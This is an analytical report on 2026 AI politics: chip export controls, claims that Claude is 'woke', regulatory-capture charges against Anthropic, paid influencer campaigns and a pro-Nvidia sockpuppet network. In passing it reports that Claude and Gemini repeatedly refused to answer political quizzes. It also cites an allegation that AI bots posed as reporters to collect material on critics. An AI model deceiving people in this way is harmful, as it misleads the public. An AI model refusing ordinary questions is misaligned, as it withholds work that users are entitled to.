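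The same evidence also shows that the controls leak badly. If enough chips reach China anyway, the controls cost Nvidia sales without achieving much. Supporters of the controls usually answer that smuggled chips are scarce and expensive, and that Washington should close the gaps. In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), the export control specialist Chris McGuire complained that the administration had blocked Canadians from using Anthropic's new models while leaving loopholes that could let the chips behind such models reach China. Anthropic also wants those loopholes closed. According to a summary by Fudan University, Amodei proposed in a policy essay this year that the United States and its allies form a coalition to tighten chip controls.

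The value of denying China chips depends a good deal on timing. Anthropic published a paper this year with two scenarios for 2028, one in which the United States has a commanding lead and another in which China is level. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects that this assumes the competition will be decided within about two years, and adds that Amodei had earlier given 2026 or 2027 as the date. Denying China chips for even two or three years matters a lot if the decisive period is short, but if the competition lasts for decades, China has time to build its own chip industry, and losing the Chinese market to Huawei matters more. A slip of a year or two in the predicted date is a weak objection given how fast AI has advanced in 2026, but nobody can be sure that the competition will have a decisive moment at all.

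The sellers' arguments are also hard to reconcile. If Huawei's systems are comparable to Nvidia's, Chinese customers have less reason to become dependent on Nvidia. If they aren't, the H200 gives Chinese developers something valuable that they can't get at home. Beijing wants its own chip industry in either case, and Chinese companies can train models on American chips while Huawei improves. The evidence supports the critics' claim that H200s would help Chinese developers, but it is much harder to say whether the controls can remain effective for long enough to justify their drawbacks.

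### Is Claude "woke"?

The charge combines a claim about Claude's answers with one about the people who make Claude. The claim about the answers is easier to check.

Anthropic trains Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and to use neutral terms. Claude should also be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a view well enough that people who hold it would accept the description as their own. Anthropic tested several models for even-handedness in 2025 and gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 94%, Fortune (2025) reported. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The score deserves some suspicion because Anthropic designed the test, though the company would presumably have ranked its own model first if it had wanted to flatter it.

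Outside testing gives conservatives some evidence for the complaint that Claude leans left. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* covers a 2026 investigation that counted how many of each model's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. These made up 80% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 70% from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and 43% from Claude Opus 4.8. Claude presented both sides in its other answers and never gave only right-leaning arguments. The results depend on the questions, and an answer with one side's arguments isn't necessarily wrong.

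Consumers' Research made a much stronger claim, that Claude "almost exclusively" promotes far-left ideology. That doesn't fit these results, in which Claude gave both sides most of the time and leaned less than GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek. It also doesn't fit research by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, on the model Anthropic offered when the alert came out. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini repeatedly refused to answer two political quizzes, while the other chatbots' guardrails were easy to get round. The researchers also think developers can't remove political bias entirely, because of how they train the models.

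The claim about people starts from facts that Anthropic mostly doesn't dispute. *'I Don't Think Morality Is Objective'* (Sibarium, 2026) examined the ethicists behind Claude's constitution, an 84-page document that Anthropic uses to train the model in judgement and character. Somebody has to decide what good character is, and it is reasonable to ask who. The Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, complained to Fox News that chatbots rely too much on left-wing media, and the Fox article also noted that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have ties to the Democratic Party. The Daily Signal's *AI Claims Political Neutrality* found that the Ford Foundation, which funds many left-of-centre causes, had bought $5 million of Anthropic shares in 2024. That is a tiny stake in Anthropic, and it would not give the foundation any say over how Claude answers questions.

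Amodei replied in October 2025 that Anthropic hires Republicans and Democrats on merit, like every other major AI company, and that its advisory council includes senior officials from the first Trump administration. He also listed things on which Anthropic had supported Trump, such as expanding energy production for AI. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, joined the company's board in February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). These facts don't show what most of the staff believe, but they make it harder to describe the company as an arm of the Democratic Party.

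"Woke" is also a very vague word. When one of Anthropic's founders professed loyalty to "classical liberal democracy", Katie Miller, a former Trump administration adviser, called it "woke and deeply leftist ideology", according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*. Mast used the word against the other side in January, calling Nvidia "a woke DEI company with transgender bathrooms". The New Republic argued in July that the vagueness helps the administration, since companies that don't know what counts as woke AI will do more than the rules require.

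Some conservatives worry more about access than slant. Kendal (2026), in *Claude shows the future*, warned that AI companies could tilt markets and politics by denying their tools to lawful groups whose views they dislike. That is a serious concern about any company whose products people depend on, but in the best-documented case this year, the government acted against an AI company. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies and contractors to stop using its products, after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In August Judge Rita Lin voided those measures as retaliation for protected speech, according to MINT Research (2026). The government conceded that Anthropic had no back door into deployed systems and posed no unusual technical risk. Agencies may still choose another supplier through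 the normal process. Wirtschafter (2026), in *The Pentagon's 'woke AI' problem*, had argued in March that the label was politically effective but would deprive the government of one of the best tools for coding and reasoning.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Large companies sometimes benefit from strict rules because they can afford the lawyers and smaller rivals can't. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (Fortune, 2025). He combined this with the other charge, writing of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states like California. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* connects that remark with Anthropic's opposition to a part of Trump's budget bill that would have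 stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Opposing it was hardly a left-wing position, since the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy during AI race* compares Amodei to a New York cab driver who wants to keep new drivers out of the trade. Harvey (2026) applied the idea to chips in the conservative publication American Greatness, arguing that export controls would make them cheaper for Anthropic. The controls could plausibly lower prices by reducing the number of buyers, but OpenAI, Google and every other American customer would get the same discount, so Anthropic would gain no advantage over its main competitors.

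Amodei's best reply is that Anthropic has supported laws such as California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans but exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from most of its requirements. A company that wanted to crush start-ups would not support a law that mostly exempts them. Amodei added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. The reply doesn't cover every rule that Anthropic might ask for later, and even a well-designed law could help the company against a large rival that has spent less on safety.

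The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) gives the most detailed evidence for the charge. Jason Matheny, a senior technology adviser to President Biden, used a little-known law to hire staff who went on to push for policies that Anthropic supports. Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. This is a fair example of a wealthy donor's influence on government, but weaker evidence of a plan to enrich Anthropic, because Matheny left the White House in June 2022, when the company was about a year old and had not yet released Claude. The donor, the officials and Anthropic's founders may simply have shared the same worries about AI.

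Anthropic talks about danger more than its main rival, OpenAI. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) republished a Financial Times count of words about risk, regulation or restrictions in what the two companies and their chief executives published in the first half of 2026. The count was about five in every 1,000 words for Anthropic and Amodei, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Sam Altman. People who sincerely expect AI to be dangerous would talk this way, but so would people who wanted to frighten legislators, so readers can't infer Anthropic's motive from the count.

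The sales Anthropic has given up are more informative. According to Chhabra, in September 2025 it stopped selling to companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese firms, and no other leading AI developer had done so. Anthropic has also gained little from the present government. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, and Anthropic took the model offline. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* blames the company's own warnings for this and points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then came under similar controls. If Anthropic was trying to capture its regulators, it failed badly. During the dispute, anonymous officials told reporters that Amodei had been too aloof to take the White House's calls. Anthropic replied that he was on the phone with the administration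 within 75 minutes, according to Fortune (2026).

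## Who may have paid for the campaigns

Dowdell's article does not establish who paid for most of the campaigns. Its clues point to Build American AI, Innovation Council Action and Nvidia as possible payers. The clues vary a lot in quality and concern different campaigns, so good evidence that a group paid for one campaign is only weak evidence of who paid for the others.

The price doesn't rule anyone out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that clients bought 20,000 visits for each of 24 campaigns at $0.60 a visit. They would pay $288,000, plus whatever Urban Legend charges. That would be a tiny expense for Nvidia, and one wealthy person could cover it.

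### The path from donor to creator

If the client was a nonprofit, the money probably went from a donor to the nonprofit, then to a marketing firm, and then to the creators. How much of this the public can see depends mostly on what kind of organisation the client is.

AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and dark-money groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) calculates from the reports that super PACs must file that Leading the Future and a rival network spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate in New York.

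Nobody can do the same calculation for Build American AI or Innovation Council Action. Both are 501(c)(4) nonprofits, which don't have to disclose how much they have raised and spent until they file an annual return with the Internal Revenue Service, according to Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* These groups may spend money on elections as long as this is not most of their work. They must report the campaign ads they buy in federal races to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), and a PAC must report donations it receives from them. Spending to promote an article on chip exports usually doesn't have to be reported in this way.

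| Type of client | Where its money came from | Its payment to the marketing firm | The firm's payment to the creator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super PAC | Public | Public, though the filing may show only the first of several firms | Usually not public |
| 501(c)(4) group, outside elections | Not public | Public only if the firm is one of the group's five highest-paid contractors and received over $100,000 | Not public |
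| Company | Its own funds | Not public | Not public |

A small order could easily be missing from the contractor list in a nonprofit's tax return. At the invented prices above, one campaign costs $12,000 in fees, so a group could run eight in a year and stay below $100,000. A group whose accounts follow the calendar year also has until May 2027 to file its 2026 return, or until November with an extension. If the group hired a general consultancy that then hired Urban Legend, only the consultancy would appear in the return.

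Super PACs can also hide their spending by routing it through extra companies. Leading the Future passes much of its money to two other super PACs, Think Big and American Mission. In May, Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) announced an FEC complaint alleging that both had paid vendors through shell companies to conceal what they were buying. Each had sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware corporations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Both corporations had registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their official locations. These are allegations, and the complaint does not concern influencers, but it shows that even a legally required filing may reveal little.

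Payments to influencers can be hard to trace even when nobody intends to hide them. Schiffrin (2026), in *Bodega cats, voting rights, and freezing the rent*, found that New York City's payments to influencers for messages about things like voting and sanitation are not transparent when marketing agencies do the hiring. Semafor's *California influencer disclosures offer a glimpse at how secret money distorts American* describes more intermediaries in Tom Steyer's campaign for governor of California. The campaign hired several agencies, and the main one, Group Project Digital, set up a marketplace on another company's platform where creators could find paid work. Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley (2026), in *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy*, report that state officials investigated posts in which influencers did not disclose that the campaign had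 paid them, and closed the case without fines.

When a campaign is for a candidate, officials can at least question the candidate, but a tracked link on X can be traced only to Urban Legend, not to whoever paid for the campaign.

### Build American AI

Leading the Future, the super PAC behind Build American AI, launched in August 2025 and opposes AI regulation that it thinks would hold back innovation. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that, according to FEC filings, its network has received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The filings list the couple as donors rather than OpenAI, although people often describe the network as "OpenAI-funded".

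Leading the Future borrowed its structure from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, and the two share a strategist, according to the spending tracker Citation Needed. By early November, Leading the Future had paid out roughly $52 million, including $20 million each to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

Build American AI is the nonprofit branch. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported in October that it would leave elections to the super PAC and run ads about issues, mainly the industry's preference for federal over state regulation. By the end of August 2026 it had about $50 million in cash and was starting a campaign to defend data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).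 Sludge's *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (2026) describes Andreessen and Brockman as backers of the nonprofit too. That is very plausible, but the $125 million in the filings went to the super PAC network. Even if Build American AI paid for a post, the public records would not show whose money it used.

Build American AI does pay influencers. In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering creators deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the group's message that China's progress in AI is a threat. WIRED learned of the campaign because SM4, the agency running it, invited Lorenz to take part. Several other creators had received similar offers. A press release from the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that opposes the big technology companies, reprints long extracts from her article (*OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded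 Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad*, 2026).

IBTimes UK describes two phases. Creators first posted lifestyle content, such as family routines, that also praised American AI. Later the agencies asked for a more direct message about China. In the sample script, a parent worries that China might get personal data from "me and my kids" and take American jobs, then declares support for "Team USA". Some creators declined because they didn't want to make their lifestyle videos political. Two family influencers who accepted labelled their Instagram posts as ads but did not name Build American AI.

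Lorenz had much better evidence than Dowdell about who the client was. An agency employee explained what the client wanted, and Build American AI had given influencers a briefing document. According to the document, the group had started with left-leaning women who post about lifestyle and family, and now wanted left-leaning political commentators, business and technology figures, and men who post about lifestyle.

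That campaign looks unlike the ones Dowdell found in most respects. It used another agency, offered a flat fee instead of Urban Legend's payment per conversion, and aimed at left-leaning users of TikTok and Instagram instead of conservatives on X. But these differences are weak evidence that Build American AI had nothing to do with the posts on X, because an organisation that wants support from both parties has good reason to hire one agency that knows left-leaning mothers and another that knows right-wing commentators.

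The direct evidence in Model Republic is a single labelled ad that mentioned the group. By far the simplest explanation is that the group paid for it. Someone else could have, but it is hard to see why they would. A client pays for a whole campaign, so the label is also good evidence of who paid for the other posts that promoted the same page. It is the investigation's strongest clue to any client's identity.

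Urban Legend has many clients, so one order from Build American AI does not make the group responsible for the firm's other campaigns. There is good reason to think it was not responsible for the attacks on OpenAI as "woke". Brockman is one of the super PAC's main donors, and it would be strange for the group to spend money on insulting his company. Attacks on Anthropic alone would be easier to explain, since Anthropic funds the rival network.

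The Tech Oversight Project also cites research by the Midas Project that tied Leading the Future to a fake news site, where AI bots posed as reporters to collect damaging material on the industry's critics. If that is right, people around the super PAC were willing to hide their role. But the Midas Project also published Dowdell's article, so its research is not independent support, and the research has no direct connection with Urban Legend.

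### Innovation Council Action

Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, launched Innovation Council Action at the end of March 2026 with a pledge to spend $100 million on the midterms. The group planned to promote Trump's AI agenda of resisting state AI safety laws, building data centres faster and staying ahead of China, according to MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda*. David Sacks publicly endorsed the group.

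The White House had a reason to want a group like Innovation Council Action, which looked like a more loyal alternative to Leading the Future. Transformer cites an October 2025 NBC News report that officials were displeased with the AI industry's donations to Leading the Future, a network that supports both Democrats and Republicans. One of the network's two leaders used to work for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer.

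Popular Information wrote in *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* that Budowich had received "a boatload of AI cash". When Transformer searched the records in June, it found very little sign of that money. The group had reported no spending on federal elections and no donations to federal PACs, and Transformer could find no ads from it on Meta's or Google's platforms. A video the group had posted on YouTube in late April had 15 views.

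The paperwork was also odd. On 29 April Charles Gantt, an officer of the group, filed to dissolve it and revoked the dissolution 11 minutes later. The next day he filed to close Innovation Council PAC, a committee formed in October 2025 that had listed the same website as the nonprofit. The committee had neither raised nor spent any money, according to *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026). A spokesperson told Transformer that the group's spending plans had never depended on that committee.

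Hashim wrote in November that the $100 million "never materialized". That is a fair conclusion about election spending, which would have left a record, but a weaker one about other spending, because the group could have paid for influencers, events or research without having to disclose it yet. The lack of visible spending is therefore hardly any evidence against the group having hired Urban Legend, since doing so would have cost only a tiny fraction of $100 million.

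Hashim also found a recent filing in Utah that lists the group's three directors. Mark Woolway is the president of Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm that Sacks founded in 2017, and Brian Murray is its chief operating officer. The third, Chris Applegate, appears to be a political fundraiser who manages Vice President JD Vance's relations with donors. Budowich is not on the list. A spokesperson for Craft said the firm "is not a donor or involved in the group" and that its employees may serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity.

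Craft's denial and the filing can both be true, since executives do sit on the boards of charities and campaign groups that have nothing to do with their employers. But two of the group's three directors run Sacks' firm, which makes it hard to believe that Sacks is just an outside admirer. This overlap makes the connection between Sacks and the group much firmer, but it doesn't directly show who paid the influencers, and the connection between the group and the posts still depends on other evidence.

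Most of that evidence comes from the promotion of articles written by Jordan Schachtel, the group's policy adviser. The group would want its adviser's work read, but so would Schachtel and whoever published the articles, and an outside admirer could also have paid. Innovation Council Action is probably the most likely single payer, but it could easily be just as likely that someone else paid.

If the paid promotion of Schachtel's articles began only after Schachtel joined the group, that would suggest the group paid for it. It would also suggest this if influencers promoted only the articles on subjects the group campaigns about.

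Before Dowdell's article appeared, The Midas Project had published evidence suggesting that a paid influencer campaign had amplified some of Innovation Council Action's social media videos, according to Hashim. If so, this is better evidence that the group paid for a campaign than the promotion of Schachtel's articles is, because few others would pay to spread the group's videos. However, Hashim says only that the evidence suggests a paid campaign, and Hashim's article and the earlier piece come from the same publisher. Innovation Council Action did not respond to Hashim's request for comment on the directors.

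The dates make it doubtful that the group paid for everything. Dowdell's campaigns go back more than a year, so the earliest began at least four months before the group launched. The Upward News article on the H200 may also predate the launch. Its title calls the sales Trump's "latest move", which suggests that it came out soon after the decision in December 2025 or the formal approval in January. The PAC with the same website already existed by then, so the group could have been working quietly before it announced itself and its $100 million.

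### Nvidia

The campaigns that promoted Nvidia's letter, the interview with Huang and the article praising H200 sales all served Nvidia's interests. That gives the company a motive but does not show that it paid, because others had much the same motive. AMD also wants looser export controls, Trump's allies wanted to defend a decision that many Republicans in Congress disliked, and Nvidia's investors stood to gain from higher sales. If ten organisations had about equally good reasons to pay for a campaign, motive alone would give each a one in ten chance of being the client. Nvidia's chance should be higher because it had more money at stake than most, but nobody can say how much higher.

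The letter on open-weights AI is somewhat better evidence that Nvidia paid than the H200 article is, because companies often pay to promote their own statements, whereas anyone might pay to promote a favourable piece in a newsletter. But if this is the letter that Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft also signed, they had a reason to promote it too. The interview with Huang is even more ambiguous. According to Hashim, Innovation Council Action regularly posts videos of Huang, so a campaign to spread the interview would suit that group about as well as Nvidia.

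It would be surprising if Nvidia had paid for the "woke" campaigns. Anthropic and OpenAI are important customers, and Nvidia has agreed to invest in Anthropic. Nvidia's dispute with Anthropic was public and concerned chip exports. Paying influencers to complain about the politics of Anthropic's staff would do little to help Nvidia's sales in China and might annoy a large customer.

No tracked link, filing or influencer is publicly known to have identified Nvidia as a client of Urban Legend. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, published six days before Dowdell's article, is about a separate network of fake accounts. Evidence about who ran those accounts would not show who paid real influencers.

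Nvidia does not seem to have commented publicly on Dowdell's article. Its silence is not very informative, because Nvidia was dealing with Huang's resignation when the article appeared and companies often ignore reports that don't directly accuse them. A denial would not have settled much either, because a company could fund a nonprofit that hires Urban Legend and still truthfully say that it has never paid an influencer.

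### Other possible clients

The simplest explanation is that the people whose pages the influencers promoted paid for the campaigns. "Woke AI Exposed" is on the website of Consumers' Research, and an organisation that makes a campaign page normally wants visitors. Unless there is evidence for somebody else, Consumers' Research is a more plausible funder of that campaign than Nvidia or either of the dark-money groups. Its involvement would also explain the attacks on OpenAI, which Build American AI and Nvidia would have little reason to fund. However, Dowdell does not report that Consumers' Research paid, and a donor who liked the page could have paid instead.

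Lyceum and Upward News may also have paid to find readers for their own articles, and the obvious suspect for promoting the Trending Politics articles is whoever sponsored them. Someone else probably paid to promote the three articles that urged caution about AI, since neither Nvidia nor an anti-regulation group had much reason to do so. The campaigns therefore very likely had several funders.

### Warning about China while defending chip sales

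Build American AI's script presented Chinese AI as a threat, while some influencers linked to Urban Legend defended chip sales that would improve Chinese AI. It seems unlikely that the same client would pay for both.

But many people sincerely want both to beat China and to sell it chips, because they see Chinese dependence on American chips as a way to beat it. Innovation Council Action publicly combines the two views, listing surpassing China among its aims and circulating videos of Huang, the best-known advocate of selling chips there. Both messages can also help people who want fewer rules. Fear of China is a popular argument against regulating AI companies at home, and Chinese dependence is an argument against restricting what they sell abroad.

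The two messages would probably clash if the same person heard both, since someone newly worried about Chinese AI may well ask why Washington lets Nvidia supply it. A client could avoid this by sending the messages to different audiences, and the audiences here were politically very far apart. Leading the Future's network already sends conflicting messages to different audiences. Koltai found that it funded one ad praising a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Conflicting messages are therefore poor evidence of separate clients, at least in this network.

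The interests of the people behind Build American AI are better evidence. OpenAI competes with Chinese developers, so Brockman has little to gain from helping them get H200s. Andreessen Horowitz invests in American AI start-ups, which need computing power and gain nothing obvious when Chinese companies bid for the same chips. The group's reported priorities have been federal regulation and data centres, and neither requires it to defend exports. A donor may still support the sales out of loyalty to Trump or because they find the argument about dependence convincing. Still, it seems more likely that the campaigns for chip sales had a different client from the one that paid for warnings about China, probably somebody closer to Nvidia or to the administration.

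## Two other online campaigns on Nvidia's side

Model Republic had already reported on two other groups of accounts that took Nvidia's side on chip exports. In January 2026 about a dozen conservative accounts on X suddenly attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that would let Congress review and block chip sales to US adversaries. Since November 2025 several hundred apparently fake accounts have defended Nvidia and insulted its critics. Tyler Johnston investigated both groups for Model Republic, which published the articles on 17 January and 10 November.

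### The January posts

Johnston quotes 13 posts from 12 accounts. Brad Parscale, who once managed Trump's re-election campaign, posted at 10:49 on the morning of 15 January, the day after the H200 approval. The activist Laura Loomer posted at 8:37 that evening. Nine other accounts posted between those times, and Defiant L's posted the next day. Together the accounts had about 9.2 million followers, though many people presumably follow several of them. The bill was four weeks old and had received little public attention until then.

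Johnston compared the posts and counted the accounts that used similar language:

- Eight wrote about winning or losing the "AI race".
- Seven complained that the bill would "strip" Trump of power, authority or control.
- Five said it would hand control to Congress or the Democrats.
- Four invoked Trump's authority as "Commander in Chief".
- Four said Democrats or Congress would get a "veto".
- Three named Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats.
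- Three blamed "Never Trumpers" and people who had worked for Obama or Biden.
- Three referred to the president's constitutional authority.
- Two used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners".

Some of these similarities mean very little. Politicians of both parties talk about the AI race all the time, and "strip" is an obvious verb for anyone who thinks a bill takes power from the president. Johnston also counts loosely in places. Johnston writes that three accounts referred to "constitutionally mandated authority", but in the passages quoted in the article, only one uses those words and two others use "constitutional authority".

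However, the quoted posts also share phrases that Johnston's list leaves out. Two posts say that "House Republicans are being lied to", two say that the Act "is being proposed to" weaken Trump, and two complain that it would tie the president's hands. Longer or rarer phrases like these are better evidence of a shared text than "AI race" is.

The best evidence is that Joey Mannarino and an account called Not Jerome Powell both wrote "AI" with a lowercase L instead of a capital I. The letters look the same in many fonts, but someone typing is unlikely to make this mistake, because they would have to release the shift key and also hit the wrong letter. It is a common mistake when software reads text from an image. Mannarino's post spells "AI" correctly in its first sentence and incorrectly after that, as it would if someone had written an opening and pasted in the rest. The quoted parts of the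 two posts otherwise have little wording in common, so it seems more likely that both took text from the same longer document than that one copied the other.

That is good evidence about two accounts but weaker evidence about the other ten. Johnston also picked out posts that resembled each other, and doesn't report how many conservatives attacked the bill that week in their own words. If hundreds did, similar posts from 12 accounts would be less surprising. The timing has an innocent explanation too, since the H200 approval had just put chip exports in the news.

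### Errors about the bill

Several of the posts got basic facts wrong. Fight With Memes, an account with 225,000 followers, wrote that "a long list of degenerate Democrats" had sponsored the bill. Mast and every co-sponsor at the time were Republicans. Loomer warned that Jeffries could "greenlight" chip sales to China if Democrats won the House. But the bill lets Congress block sales, so a Democratic House couldn't use it to push through a sale the administration opposed.

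Johnston treats the claim about Trump's constitutional authority as a matter of interpretation. The bill is modeled on the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, and few people think that law stripped presidents of their power over foreign policy.

Shared mistakes are usually better evidence of copying than shared facts, because people who read a bill separately should agree about what is in it but will rarely misread it in the same way. The mistake about the sponsors is weaker evidence than most, because a Trump supporter who hadn't read the bill might well assume that Democrats were behind any attempt to limit Trump's power. It was also convenient for opponents of the bill, who needed Republicans in Congress to turn against a Republican proposal.

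On 15 January David Sacks, at the White House, shared the post by Wall Street Mav, an account with 1.7 million followers, and added the word "Correct". Johnston acknowledges that Sacks may have been endorsing the argument about presidential power and not the errors. Influencers who wanted to support the administration had a reason to post the same thing for free.

### Ties to Influenceable

Influenceable is a public relations firm that pays conservative influencers to post. In March 2025 the journalist Nick Sortor revealed that it had offered them $1,000 or more per post to criticise Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s effort to stop people from buying soda with food aid. According to Model Republic, the firm supplied talking points and pictures of Trump drinking Diet Coke, and the resulting posts were nearly identical. The Texas Tribune reported in August 2023 that Influenceable recruited young influencers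 to defend Ken Paxton, the impeached attorney general of Texas, and to promote the film *Sound of Freedom*.

The soda campaign is a close precedent for the January posts because both involved sudden interest in a dull policy question and near-identical language. At $1,000 each, the 13 posts against the Act would have cost $13,000.

Johnston found documented or apparent ties between Influenceable and six of the 12 accounts, but some are much closer than others. Parscale's company, Campaign Nucleus, is a partner of Influenceable, and Parscale has spoken at the firm's networking events. Wall Street Mav and Defiant L's both posted about *Homestead*, a film that Influenceable promoted, and said the posts were part of a paid partnership. This shows that the two accounts accept money for posts and sometimes disclose it. Their disclosure is a slight reason to think that nobody paid for their unlabelled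 posts on the bill.

The evidence about Loomer, Ryan Fournier and Gentry Gevers is weaker. All three defended Paxton and praised films that Influenceable had promoted, in some cases with the same hashtags or insults as other accounts in its network. But plenty of conservatives liked *Sound of Freedom* and supported Paxton without being paid. Influenceable's business is also to recruit conservative influencers, so almost any dozen large conservative accounts might include several with some connection to the firm.

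Johnston acknowledges that the ties do not "prove these accounts were paid for the AI OVERWATCH posts specifically", and does not know whether Influenceable or any other organisation was involved. Johnston suggests that the talking points may have circulated within "a close-knit ideological community" whose members chose to use them. The typo is equally consistent with that explanation and with a paid campaign.

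### Denials and Mast's reply

Model Republic asked Nvidia, Influenceable and the nine accounts it could reach for comment on a Friday night and published on the Saturday. None had replied by then, but they had less than a day, so their silence is almost no evidence either way. Loomer had previously strongly denied that anyone pays for her posts, although the Wall Street Journal has reported that she received funding from entities with aligned political interests. Nvidia also did not respond to the Daily Caller News Foundation, which covered the story and noted that no direct evidence linked the influencers to a paid campaign.

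Huang had publicly stated Nvidia's own position earlier that month, saying that the Commerce Department had responsibility for export controls "for good reason" and that one enforcer in government was plenty.

Mast was much less cautious than Johnston. On 17 January he addressed Huang on X, accusing "you and your paid minions" of fighting to sell millions of chips to Chinese military companies, and offered to debate him. In another post, also quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, he told the influencers that they had copied Nvidia's talking points so closely that "you all made the same spelling error". Only two of them had made it, and nobody had shown that the talking points came from Nvidia. Mast was defending his own bill and cited no evidence of payment beyond what Johnston had found. Techdirt also went further than Johnston, writing that lobbying firms "appear to have leveraged"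 the influencers, but said it was unclear who was funding the operation.

It therefore seems likely that some of the accounts worked from a common text. Whether anyone paid them to use it is still unknown.

### The sockpuppet network

Johnston's November article identifies over 400 accounts that appear to be sockpuppets (fake accounts posing as ordinary users) and to have spent years promoting messages for various clients. They began posting in support of Nvidia in November 2025, about a month before Trump announced the H200 decision, and have since done so thousands of times on X, Bluesky and Reddit.

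The accounts post mainly about export controls, but they have also defended Nvidia as a company, played down chip smuggling, attacked Anthropic for its views on AI safety and dismissed calls to slow AI development. When the Financial Times reported in early November 2026 on Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, dozens of them objected that the story relied on anonymous sources. Six wrote in nearly the same words that Huang had made clear in May that Nvidia's newest chips, Blackwell and Rubin, weren't going to China. This was a weak defence, because the chip in dispute for most of the year had been the older H200.

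Much of the activity was rude replies to people who wanted tighter limits. Chris McGuire, the export control specialist, received more than 100 from dozens of accounts. One reply in August called him "incredibly loud but no substance". One account called Elizabeth Warren "pure evil", and another replied "Peabrains" to the House committee on China and its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar. The network also attacked Amodei and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had argued with Huang in a widely shared interview.

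### How the accounts were grouped

Several signs connect the accounts. Some made the same point in nearly the same words within days of each other, and they kept returning to the same critics. One account posted the same reply to a congresswoman three times in eight minutes.

X lists about 80% of the accounts as based in the United States. For nearly all of those, it warns that the location may not be accurate, which suggests that the user connected through a VPN or proxy, which hides a user's location. Real Americans use VPNs too, but it would be strange for nearly everyone in a group of more than 300 day traders, artists and nurse's aides to do so. This is good evidence as long as Johnston didn't use the warning to choose the accounts.

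The network also supports the Rapid Support Forces, a side in Sudan's civil war that the United States has accused of genocide. This may be the most revealing sign that the network is a service for hire. Some people sincerely like Nvidia, and a few sincerely support the Rapid Support Forces, but a large group of supposedly ordinary Americans is unlikely to care about both.

Each account could look ordinary on its own. Even 4,000 posts about Nvidia would be only ten per account over the year, fewer than many real investors write, so researchers look for traces that accounts share. DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) examined a different network with apparent connections to Stoic, an Israeli firm that Meta and OpenAI had linked to an influence operation. Some of the accounts posted links to websites that Stoic had created,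 one followed the account of another Stoic site, and several stopped posting on the same day, 28 May.

This kind of analysis can mistake real people for fakes. The Israeli company Cyabra reported that fake profiles had attacked Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, on X before an election. Faktisk.no's *Israeli AI firm claims fake profiles targeted Norwegian PM* reports that several of the accounts Cyabra had labelled fake belonged to real people, whom its fact-checkers contacted. One of them, Chris, said he was "definitely a real human being". Some of Johnston's 400 accounts could also belong to real people who like Nvidia and post rude, repetitive messages. A few mistakes would hardly affect the case that a network exists, but they are a reason not to call any particular account fake because of its opinions alone.

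### The alleged Israeli link

Model Republic traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business. The operation is apparently Koios, a company named in the article's web address.

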